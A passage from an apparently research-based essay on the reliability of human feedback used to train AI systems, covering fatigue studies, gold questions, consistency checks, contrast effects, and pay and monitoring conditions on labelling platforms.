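Hata and colleagues tested the fatigue account on a far larger scale, using 5.4 million descriptions, about 830,000 question-and-answer pairs and about 2.5 million checks from work on an image dataset. Other workers voted on whether each description or answer was correct, and a check counted as accurate if it matched the majority. Average accuracy changed by about one point over a worker's time on the task, and in the checking work it went up, although the researchers had expected quality to drop noticeably.

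They also examined signs of effort other than accuracy. About 7 percent of the workers who wrote descriptions, and 2 percent of those who wrote questions, gradually began reusing phrases that fit almost any image. These phrases were true, so they passed the majority vote. A worker training an agent might do the equivalent by always preferring the longer answer, which is often defensible and requires no reading.

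The study is good evidence that workers do not wear out over months, but it does not test whether they tire within a session. Hata and colleagues measured time as a share of all the tasks a worker completed. Suppose a worker's accuracy falls steadily from 95 to 85 percent in each of fifty three-hour sessions. Each tenth of the worker's record contains five whole sessions and averages 90 percent, so the graph is flat even though the worker tires in every session. The tasks also took only three or four minutes, and workers could stop after any of them. The researchers suggest that people may have taken a break or left when they felt tired, which a trainer who has to complete a long fixed session cannot do.

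In the pressed-plant study, online volunteers who labelled more images were more accurate, but this comparison is between different people. Seventy volunteers stopped after one image, while 23 labelled more than a hundred, and those 23 may have been better from the start. To show improvement, Brenskelle and colleagues would have had to compare the same person's accuracy on early and late images.

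Only the tweet study found a large decline. Its measure, Randolph's kappa, is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of pairs of labels that match and k is the number of possible labels. With five labels, the fall in κ from 0.92 to 0.60 means that matching pairs dropped from about 94 to 68 percent. Two of the three students also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as labelling on autopilot.

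Their own analysis offers another explanation. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within one minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers think that people who label at the same time are in a similar state and so distinguish negative from neutral in a similar way. Students who worked at the same time may also have been sitting together and talking, which would have inflated the early agreement. With three people and no answer key, the study cannot show whether anyone's accuracy fell.

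### Gold questions

A requester, the person or company that posts the work, can check whether a particular worker's accuracy is falling by mixing in gold questions, which have known answers, at random places and tracking the share the worker gets right. This is the most direct check, and averages from published studies can't replace it because they don't describe individual workers. Hata and colleagues tested this method with 1,134 workers. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions about images, three of them gold, and a worker's rating was the share correct among the last 30 gold questions. They wrote 11,290 different gold questions so that workers could not memorize them.

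Some workers had to keep a rating of 96 percent and others only 70 percent, and half of each group could see their rating. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but the requirement did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers with the 96 percent requirement who could see their rating, 200 stopped working after they fell below it.

Many of those 200 may have been unlucky rather than careless. The 96 percent rule allowed one mistake in 30. A worker who consistently gets 95 percent of gold questions right will make two or more mistakes in about 45 percent of such windows, so a rule this strict drives away good workers. The 70 percent rule allowed eight mistakes, so the same worker would almost never fail it. However, a worker whose accuracy had slipped to 80 percent would still pass about 87 percent of the time, so this rule reliably catches only larger drops.

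The answer key can also be wrong. To make the key for the pressed-plant study, three of the researchers labelled 6,000 images, discussed the doubtful ones and wrote detailed rules. Brenskelle and colleagues still found a few errors each time they compared the key with new labels from volunteers or a program. A worker who gives the right answer to a faulty gold question gets marked as careless.

Requesters can avoid disputed answers by using very easy questions, such as whether a picture of a woman in a white dress shows "a very tall sailboat". These questions help detect lapses in attention but reveal little about how well a worker makes fine judgements. They also understate lapses, because a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. If a worker clicks at random on a share λ of the items and is otherwise always right, the expected score is 1 − λ/2. A score of 90 percent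 can therefore mean that the worker clicked at random on a fifth of the items.

### Eighteen right, then fifteen

Suppose a worker gets 18 of 20 gold questions right in the first hour (90 percent) and 15 of 20 in the third (75 percent). A requester might well conclude that the worker is tired.

Chance could easily produce the same result. The worker made seven mistakes in forty questions. If tiredness played no part, each mistake was as likely to fall in one hour as in the other. Under that assumption, Fisher's exact test gives about a 41 percent chance of a split at least as uneven as two and five. Researchers usually want this figure below 5 percent before they call a difference real.

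A confidence interval shows how large the change might be. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.118.

The approximate 95 percent interval is the observed drop of 0.15 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.118. It runs from a gain of 8 percentage points to a loss of 38, so the worker's accuracy may have fallen sharply or not at all.

If the percentages stayed at 90 and 75, the interval would just exclude zero with 48 gold questions in each hour. But a requester who planned for 48 would have only about an even chance of detecting a real drop of this size, because the observed drop will often come out smaller than the true one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the number needed in each hour is roughly

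n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 97,

so about 100 per hour. Smaller declines take far more. A drop from 90 to 80 percent needs about 200 gold questions per hour, and a drop from 90 to 85 needs nearly 700.

Few tasks have room for that many gold questions. The workers in the image experiment would have seen about 45 an hour, at three per four-minute task. Reading tasks are much slower. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At those speeds a trainer would compare 9 to 33 pairs an hour, which is too few even if every pair were a gold question.

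An average decline across a group is much easier to detect than a decline in one worker. If 50 workers each answered 20 gold questions per hour and their overall accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first hour to 75 percent in the second, the 95 percent confidence interval for the decline would be roughly 12 to 18 points, provided that workers changed by similar amounts. That result would justify shorter sessions for everyone, but it would not identify which workers had declined. Testing every worker separately also creates false alarms. Among 1,000 workers whose accuracy never changed, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level could wrongly flag up to about 25 as having declined.

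### Repeated items

When a question has no indisputable answer, as is the case for many chatbot questions, a requester can show the worker the same pair of answers later in the session, with their sides swapped, and check whether the worker gives the same judgement.

Even alert workers change their choices, most often on close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a worker who compares the same two equally good answers twice will make the same choice only half the time. That rises to 61 percent when one answer leads by one point and 91 percent when it leads by three. If the repeated pairs in the third hour are closer than those in the first, self-consistency will fall without any loss of attention. The requester should therefore compare repeats of similar difficulty, or use pairs on which rested workers nearly always agree with themselves.

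Repeats can also hide a problem, because a worker who recognizes the pair may give the remembered answer without reading it again. Spacing the repeats further apart makes this less likely, but gives the worker more time to change their mind for good reasons.

### Response times

Response times are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because nearly everyone speeds up with practice. In the tweet study, the time between labels was almost the same for tweets the students agreed on and tweets they disagreed on. The biggest gain in speed also came well before the biggest drop in agreement. Slow responses are no better as a sign of care. The students in the medical comparisons took longer when they felt less certain, and a worker who leaves a task open while doing something else will seem to have thought about it for a long time.

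Extreme speed is more suspicious, since nobody can judge a text faster than they can read it. One student in the story comparisons took a median of 108 seconds per pair to read about 1,000 words and make six judgements. The researchers examined this student's work and kept it, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader whose pace had stayed consistent, with no sign of rushing towards the end. They then recalculated the results without each student in turn. Leaving out the fast student changed the results by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while leaving out some of the slower students changed them by up to 4.1.

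Keeping the student was reasonable, but these checks could not rule out inattention. Someone who skimmed from the first pair onwards would also have kept a steady pace. The recalculation was an even weaker check. The students preferred the "reasoning" model's story in 55 percent of cases, and someone who picked at random would have chosen it about half the time, so removing that person would have changed the overall figure by only about one percentage point. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the students also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so disagreement with the others could not have exposed a careless reader. Repeating a few pairs would have been more informative.

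The researchers also asked the students about fatigue afterwards. Four of the seven reported none. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their judgements and two answered "maybe". Such a survey is easy to run, but people may not notice their own lapses, and paid workers may hesitate to admit them.

### Runs of identical answers

Runs of identical answers can reveal straightlining, which is choosing the same option repeatedly without judging each item, but careful workers produce them too. If a worker judges 100 pairs and the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, chance will produce about three runs of five or more identical clicks. A requester who flagged every run of ten or more would wrongly flag more than 80 of 1,000 careful workers after one such session each.

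Runs of the same label grow longer when one label is more common than the others. If a worker uses each label with a fixed probability p, independently of the previous item, the average run length is 1 / (1 − Σp²), summed over the labels. The final tweet dataset was about 15 percent positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. The students' averages rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, only slightly above what a random order would produce. A batch with 60 percent neutral tweets, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive would raise the average to 1.85 even if attention didn't drop.

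Long runs of identical answers are a less reliable sign of carelessness in live scoring, because a competent agent earns many "good" ratings in a row. The requester can correct for an uneven mix of right answers by comparing a worker's runs with those of other workers on the same items. A careless worker can still avoid detection by alternating between left and right.

### Stress sensors

Rother and colleagues tried a physical signal, having students wear a sensor that measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating and so with stress. For each of thirty items, a student saw ten facts about a person, such as age, alcohol consumption and liver enzymes, and decided whether that person was more like someone with a fatty liver or someone without one. The correct answers came from liver scans.

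Skin conductance did not predict whether an answer was correct, nor did the time taken or the student's certainty. Conductance also showed no clear change during the task. These results are weak evidence against sensors in general, because only 437 of the students' 870 answers were correct, no better than chance. Stress might still accompany errors on a task that people can do well. But such a sensor would miss a calm, inattentive worker and might flag a careful one working on a hard item. Few crowdworkers are likely to wear one at home.

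The same experiment shows a problem with treating the majority's answer as correct, a common substitute for gold questions. On ten of the thirty items, at least three quarters of the students agreed on the wrong answer, and on four of those ten, all 29 did. Majority scoring would have made a worker who answered these items correctly look careless.

Speed and runs are easy to monitor but produce many false alarms, so a requester can use them to decide whom to check and then give those workers extra gold questions. The requester should judge them only on the new questions, because among hundreds of workers some will have had a bad stretch by luck, and counting the answers that got them flagged would make their accuracy look worse than it is.

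## Why the same trainer judges the same behaviour differently

A trainer may rate a move 4 out of 5 early in a session and 2 out of 5 an hour later because they are tired. They may also have just watched a better player, never had a firm opinion of the move, or switched from one reasonable standard to another. The last three causes can occur in a session too short to tire anyone.

### An average player looks worse after an expert

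Crowdworkers who trained the virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. Ramesh and colleagues looked for a *contrast effect*, in which a judgement shifts away from whatever the person saw last. They ran six experiments with 150 Mechanical Turk workers each, 900 in all.

Each worker rated two recordings of Atari play from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The first showed a beginner, a middling agent or an expert, depending on the worker's randomly chosen group. The second showed every group a middling agent, which scored about half as much as a fully trained one. Workers could not see the game score, but they could tell the three skill levels apart. In Pong, they gave the beginner 1.9 on average, the middling agent 2.6 and the expert 4.5.

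The researchers' baseline was the ratings that the middle group gave its first recording, before those workers had seen any other agent. In all three games, workers rated the middling agent below this baseline after watching an expert and above it after watching a beginner. Ramesh and colleagues report test statistics rather than average differences in points, but we can roughly estimate the size of the effect from them. With no contrast effect, a randomly chosen worker who had just seen the expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen baseline worker 50 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The actual figures were 34 percent in Pong, 37 percent in Beam Rider and 36 percent in Breakout. For workers who had seen the beginner, they were 66, 67 and 69 percent.

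Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because nobody rated more than two recordings and tiredness would have pushed both groups in the same direction. The experiments compared different people, so they do not show the same person's ratings changing. However, random assignment makes it reasonable to expect that the same worker would have rated the agent differently after a different first recording.

The other three experiments varied the conditions in Pong. When workers could see the game score, they still overrated the middling agent after watching a beginner, but the underrating after watching an expert became too small to distinguish from chance. The contrast effect also appeared when the second recording came from 60 percent of the way through the agent's training, but not clearly at 80 percent. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that by then workers could hardly tell the agent from the expert.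 If so, contrast matters most while an agent's play still varies visibly from one game to the next.

Order can affect judgements in other ways too. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) lists studies in which people ranked later items higher, judged an item as more like the previous one, or graded job candidates harshly to make up for earlier generosity. Ratings that drift up or down during a session are therefore weak evidence of fatigue.

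### A simulated trainer who gets harder to please

To estimate the damage to a learning agent, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a program. It computed feedback from the game's true reward:

R_h = L(C) × R_e.

Here R_e is the true reward for an action, R_h is the simulated trainer's reward, and C is the agent's highest score so far. L is a leniency factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as C rises, so the better the agent has played, the less praise it gets for the same action. The researchers tried a gradual (linear) and a steep (exponential) decline in leniency. They also had the trainer update its standard once halfway through training, every 2 million steps, or at every new high score. Training lasted 10 million steps, and the table shows the average true score over the last million.

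| Trainer's leniency | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Changes once, gradual | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Changes once, steep | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Changes every 2 million steps, gradual | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Changes every 2 million steps, steep | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Changes at every high score, gradual | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
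| Changes at every high score, steep | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The headline loss of up to 98 percent comes from Breakout, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less. A steep decline in leniency hurt the agent in every game, but a gradual decline did not always hurt it. After a single gradual decline, the agent did better than with perfect feedback in all four games. This may be chance, because training results vary from run to run and Ramesh and colleagues do not state how many runs each average covers.

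Shrinking the rewards does harm even if good actions still earn more than bad ones, because the agent in these simulations learns by comparing each reward with the one it expects. If a good action used to earn 10 and now earns 5, the agent treats it as a mistake until its expectations adjust. A trainer who changes standards at every high score could keep those expectations permanently out of date. A steep decline in rewards also leaves the agent little to learn from.

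The simulation models contrast only roughly. A person who has just watched a terrible game should become more generous, but the simulated trainer never does. The simulation could equally well represent a trainer whose praise fades for some other reason.

### Conflicting scores in chatbot data

People also contradict themselves when they rate text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for such cases. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. A program picked out prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. The researchers counted a pair as conflicting if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the differences between one person's scores.

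By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) conflicted in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. In a second count in the same paper, which used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 55 percent conflicted.

Many of these conflicts are not contradictions. In 71 of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, the person had scored two different answers to nearly identical prompts, and one answer may have been better. Only the other 65 involved the same answer.

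PluriHarms has a similar problem. All 673 cases came from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In one such pair, the first request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The average harm score was 28 for the first and 51 for the second. Anyone who scored them that far apart added to the count of conflicts, even though the researchers expected that answer. The paper's breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 conflicts were of this kind.

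Ghafouri and colleagues also counted inconsistencies more strictly and found 78 cases in which a person either scored two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart or rated the milder request as clearly worse. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The difference in wording, and not just one person's carelessness, may have contributed to this gap, since the average scores for the two requests were 80 and 65.

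The clearest contradictions are 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Researchers' explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
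| Lapse or misunderstanding | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

An attentive trainer can score the answer about Kanye West differently at different times. The answer deserves a high score for being balanced and a low one for being evasive, and the trainer's score depends on which quality they notice first.

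The small number of lapses is less informative than it looks. The researchers sorted the cases by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could have one about greetings. A greeting that someone scored without reading would therefore fall into the first group. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain all the conflicts, because they also occur among people who pass attention checks. But a person can pass a check and lose focus ten minutes later. The analysis did not examine whether conflicts became more common the longer people worked, so it cannot show how many came from fatigue.

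Inconsistent people may not be careless, and discarding their scores can change the results. In PluriHarms, people whose scores varied less within a topic rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only the more consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts.

### The same question three days later

Tiredness does not build up between two judgements made several days apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), Prolific workers compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

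An alert worker who favours one answer 80 percent of the time would be just as consistent, so this figure does not require any lapses in attention. Workers repeated 74 percent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59 percent of those they had called "slightly better". Weak preferences would produce this pattern, although with only 75 comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

Unclear items seem to have a similar effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective texts were and later rescored 250 of them. Their scores changed most on texts they had originally disagreed about. Some of this would happen anyway, because extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt. But their second scores also agreed more closely with each other than with their own first scores, which suggests both had moved towards a common standard.

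Judgements can also be quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of chatbot responses for form, for meaning and overall. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

### Teaching people to apply one rule

If people contradict themselves because they switch between standards, teaching them a single standard should help. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn one. Workers compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. The van usually loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination.

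One rule is to prefer the path that has earned more points so far, known as its *partial return*. The other is to prefer the path with less *regret*, which is the number of points the van has thrown away:

regret = best final score possible at the start − best final score still possible after the path.

Suppose the van starts seven moves from the destination, so its best possible final score is 50 − 7 = 43. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction but picks up a coin. It has earned −2 points and is now ten moves away, so the best final score is −2 + 50 − 10 = 38, and the regret is 5. Path B goes three moves towards the destination. It has earned −3 points, but the van can still finish with 43, so the regret is 0. The first rule favours A and the second favours B, so a worker who switches between them will contradict themselves even when paying full attention.

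In the first experiment, 124 Mechanical Turk workers compared paths, and some of them saw the points or the regret beside each path. In the next two experiments, groups of ten Prolific workers learned one of the rules, practised on eighteen pairs, and then judged fifty more without help. Untrained groups judged the same pairs. The table shows how often workers' choices matched each rule.

| Experiment | Rule | Without help or training | With it |
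|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown beside each path | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown beside each path | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training worked in three of the four cases, but the wording of the question may explain part of the improvement. Trained workers saw a more specific question, such as which path had the highest score so far, while untrained workers saw "Which path do you prefer?" The experiments also measured how well choices matched a rule, not whether workers repeated their own choices.

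The exception was the regret rule in a new game, where workers had to guide a spaceship to Earth under a different scoring system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game overloaded and tired the workers. They cite a survey that workers completed after judging the pairs. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), those who had learned the regret rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned the simpler rule. They also felt less able to work out the score they needed, rating their ability at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Neither difference was significant when workers stayed in the same game.

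This is weak evidence of fatigue. An average of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and each group had only ten people. The workers may have found regret too hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game, in which case they would have struggled from the first pair. Fatigue would make their choices match the rule less often towards the end of the fifty pairs, but the researchers report no comparison of early and late choices. They note that untrained workers already followed the regret rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. The training may also have helped in a way the percentages don't measure, because agents that learned from trained workers' choices played near-optimally more often than those that learned from untrained workers' choices.

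### Telling the causes apart

To find out why workers contradict themselves, a researcher could have them compare pairs of recordings for an hour, take a twenty-minute break, and then work for another ten minutes. Some pairs would appear twice in the first ten minutes, others twice in the last ten minutes before the break, and others twice after it. Half of these pairs would be clear, meaning that rested workers almost always agree on the answer, and half would be close. Just before each repeated pair, workers would see either a strong or a weak player, chosen at random. To measure contrast, workers would also rate each recording, since a strong player beforehand might lower both ratings without changing the choice.

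| Cause | When contradictions occur | Effect of the break | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More often as the hour goes on | They become rarer | They affect clear pairs as well as close ones |
| Contrast | At any time, when the preceding player differs | Little, if the preceding players stay the same | Ratings fall after a strong player and rise after a weak one |
| Unclear preference | From the start, mainly on close pairs | None | Other workers disagree about the same pairs |
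| Changed standard | Between early and late judgements, but not between two late ones | The new standard remains | Most changes go in the same direction |

Detecting fatigue requires the clear pairs. Suppose a worker answers at random on 5 percent of items when fresh and on 20 percent when tired, and otherwise always picks the better answer in a clear pair. Two fresh judgements will match about 95 percent of the time, and two tired ones 82 percent. If the break works, the match rate should return to about 95 percent. On a pair where the worker has no preference, two judgements match only half the time anyway, so even severe fatigue would not change the match rate.

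A twenty-minute break helps to distinguish fatigue from a changed standard, because it should reduce tiredness without erasing what someone has learned. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after their main work to study how their judgements developed, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of learning from those of tiredness.

Few teams collect even the basic data for this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that very few of the practitioners it interviewed checked whether people gave the same answer twice. One of them called such checks "low-hanging fruit". However, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating items makes the work longer and can increase carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least twenty others in between.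 At that rate, a worker who judges 100 pairs would repeat only five to eight, so a researcher would need to combine results from many workers to see a pattern.

The causes may also interact. A tired worker might stop thinking about the instructions and compare each player only with the last one. If so, the gap between the ratings the same behaviour gets after a strong player and after a weak one would widen during the hour and narrow again after the break.

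## How pay, pace and breaks on labour platforms affect attention

A trainer who is paid a fixed sum per comparison earns nothing during breaks. At 50 cents per comparison and three minutes each, the trainer makes $10 an hour. A trainer who rests for ten minutes of each hour has to judge 20 percent faster in the other fifty to earn the same amount. A break may well restore accuracy without increasing speed that much, and better accuracy doesn't raise the trainer's earnings unless the requester checks for it.

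Careful reading also lowers a worker's hourly pay. The same worker could double their pay to $20 an hour by spending ninety seconds on each pair. At very low rates, workers have little choice but to hurry. Oskarina Fuentes, who labels data for five platforms from her home in Medellín, earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). To make $5 an hour, she would have to finish a 5-cent task every 36 seconds or a 25-cent task every three minutes.

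Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives workers a reason to take longer than they need, so companies often add time limits. A strict limit turns hourly pay back into pay per task. If a company pays $15 an hour but credits at most ten minutes per task, workers earn at most $2.50 per task, and a worker who needs fifteen minutes makes $10 an hour.

Some pay depends on the result. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour to mathematicians for writing questions that a model could not answer. If the model quickly got a question right, the mathematician earned nothing for the time spent on it. Half of the assigned tasks paid $25 an hour for reviewing other people's questions.

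Platform work can also be done in short, attentive sessions. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, rated chatbot answers for the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks. She told Nieman Lab that she worked whenever she could, and most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. Workers who depend on the platform for rent may not be able to stop when their attention fades, as those with other income can.

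### Unpaid waiting and sudden starts

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and held 15 in-depth interviews. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. At those medians, a worker who also waited eight hours a week without pay would make about $11.75 an hour, counting the waiting time.

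These percentages may not hold for US data workers in general, because a union has an interest in documenting poor conditions and workers with grievances may be more willing to answer its questions. Unpaid time is common elsewhere too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, about a third of them unpaid.

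For a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. A Chinese version appeared as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Several of the workers had contracts with Mercor, which hires professionals to train models for AI companies. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Unlike the usual Mechanical Turk job, a single task can last hours. A worker may write a question and an ideal answer, then list everything a good answer must contain.

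One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had worked on such a project for two days when it stopped without warning. Days later, Mercor offered her a job evaluating chatbot conversations. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep. Managers on the new project announced when tasks were coming in half an hour. Workers then dropped whatever they were doing and raced through the tasks while a progress bar showed how many were left.

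The blog Almost Social (2026) quotes a similar scene from the English original. After a 7 p.m. announcement of incoming work, one worker asked how long the tasks would last, and another asked whether there would be time to sleep. Nobody could tell them, so they exchanged tips on staying awake. In an extract on Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

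Hata and colleagues suggested that long-term Mechanical Turk workers may have stayed accurate because they could stop when tired. But a worker who expects the tasks to run out within the hour has good reason to keep going even when tired.

Waiting also makes fatigue harder to measure. The platform's record of a session starts with the first task, when researchers would normally assume the worker is fresh. Someone who has spent the day listening for notifications and starts work at 7 p.m. may already be tired. Their accuracy could then be low from the first item and hardly fall afterwards, so comparing early and late items would not reveal the fatigue.

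The union's survey and the reporting show that many trainers work under conditions that should make attention worse, but neither measured how accurately the trainers judged.

### Time limits and monitoring software

In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 percent regularly received tasks they had not had enough training for. Rushing and lack of training can lead to the same mistakes, and rest would do little to prevent them in either case.

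Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed had seen requirements grow, time limits shrink and pay fall as projects went on. Katya's third project resembled her first, but she also had to find questions the model could not answer, in the same time per task and for $8 an hour less.

A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris worked under monitoring software called Insightful, which recorded his activity to the second. The company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he typed nothing for several minutes, he received a message asking whether he had been working. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

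Typing is a poor measure of attention for people who judge text. The students who compared pairs of short stories took a median of up to seven minutes per pair, and presumably spent most of that time reading. Software like Insightful could interrupt a trainer who was reading carefully, and a trainer who clicked at random every few seconds would appear active.

Chris began switching the timer off while he read instructions so that he would appear faster. He also switched it off when he reached the time limit for a task, then finished the work unpaid. If a task takes five hours but the limit is three and a half, the company's records show three and a half hours, which makes the limit look achievable. The worker loses 30 percent of their hourly pay, and any study that relies on the recorded times will underestimate how long people had been working.

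### Handing the judging to a chatbot

A worker who is short of time or energy can ask a chatbot for the answer. Dzieza interviewed a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human.

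Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI originated with *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media. Eight days earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had described people reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. For the later article, Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involved more than ten thousand people. Two of the three knew of dismissals for using AI, and one contractor claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. A dismissed contractor told Cox that the work had brought no joy and that they had "just needed a little boost".

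Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using chatbots to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. On the OpenAI projects, other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, telltale punctuation and very fast completion. These reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not use AI-detection programs, which their instructions describe as unreliable.

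Most of these signs appear only in written work. A worker who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it selects leaves no text to examine. They can also wait a few minutes before clicking, which hides the time saved.

Cox does not give a measured rate of AI use, and the number of dismissals cannot supply one. Let p be the share of workers who use AI, s the share of those users whom reviewers catch, and f the share of honest workers whom reviewers wrongly accuse. The share of all workers who get caught or accused is then

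q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose reviewers flag 10 percent of workers for using AI. If they catch half of the workers who use AI and wrongly flag 5 percent of those who don't, about 11 percent of workers use AI. If they catch only a fifth of the workers who use AI and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others, about 44 percent use it. A company could estimate these two rates by secretly giving reviewers some work that it knows to be human or AI-assisted.

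When workers use a chatbot to do their tasks, the effect on the data depends on the task. If the chatbot writes the ideal answers that a model will imitate, one concern is *model collapse*, in which models get worse when companies train them on AI-generated text. Both Cox and Dzieza mention this. If the chatbot only picks the better of two answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences instead of a person's. For example, it would learn to favour long answers if the chatbot did.

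The errors also stop being independent. Suppose three workers judge each pair, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90 percent. Now suppose two of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80 percent of the time and gives both the same answer. Those two always form the majority, so its accuracy drops to 80 percent. Agreement among the workers rises at the same time, which makes the data look more reliable.

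Checks for inattention don't solve the problem of workers using chatbots to do their tasks, because a chatbot can pass gold questions and answer repeated pairs consistently. It may judge some items more accurately than an exhausted person would. But the company needs human judgements to find out where the chatbot is wrong, and it could get the chatbot's answers directly for less money.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Choosing at random takes less effort than judging honestly, but finding the worst response requires reading the responses, so picking the worst one was sabotage and had nothing to do with fatigue.

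### Comics and betting games

Short breaks might help if monotony and long hours drive people to take shortcuts. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested this with 270 Mechanical Turk workers in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. Each worker rated Wikipedia articles, merged entries in a database or made quick yes-or-no judgements to identify the subjects of images. Every task offered at least an hour of work and included gold questions.

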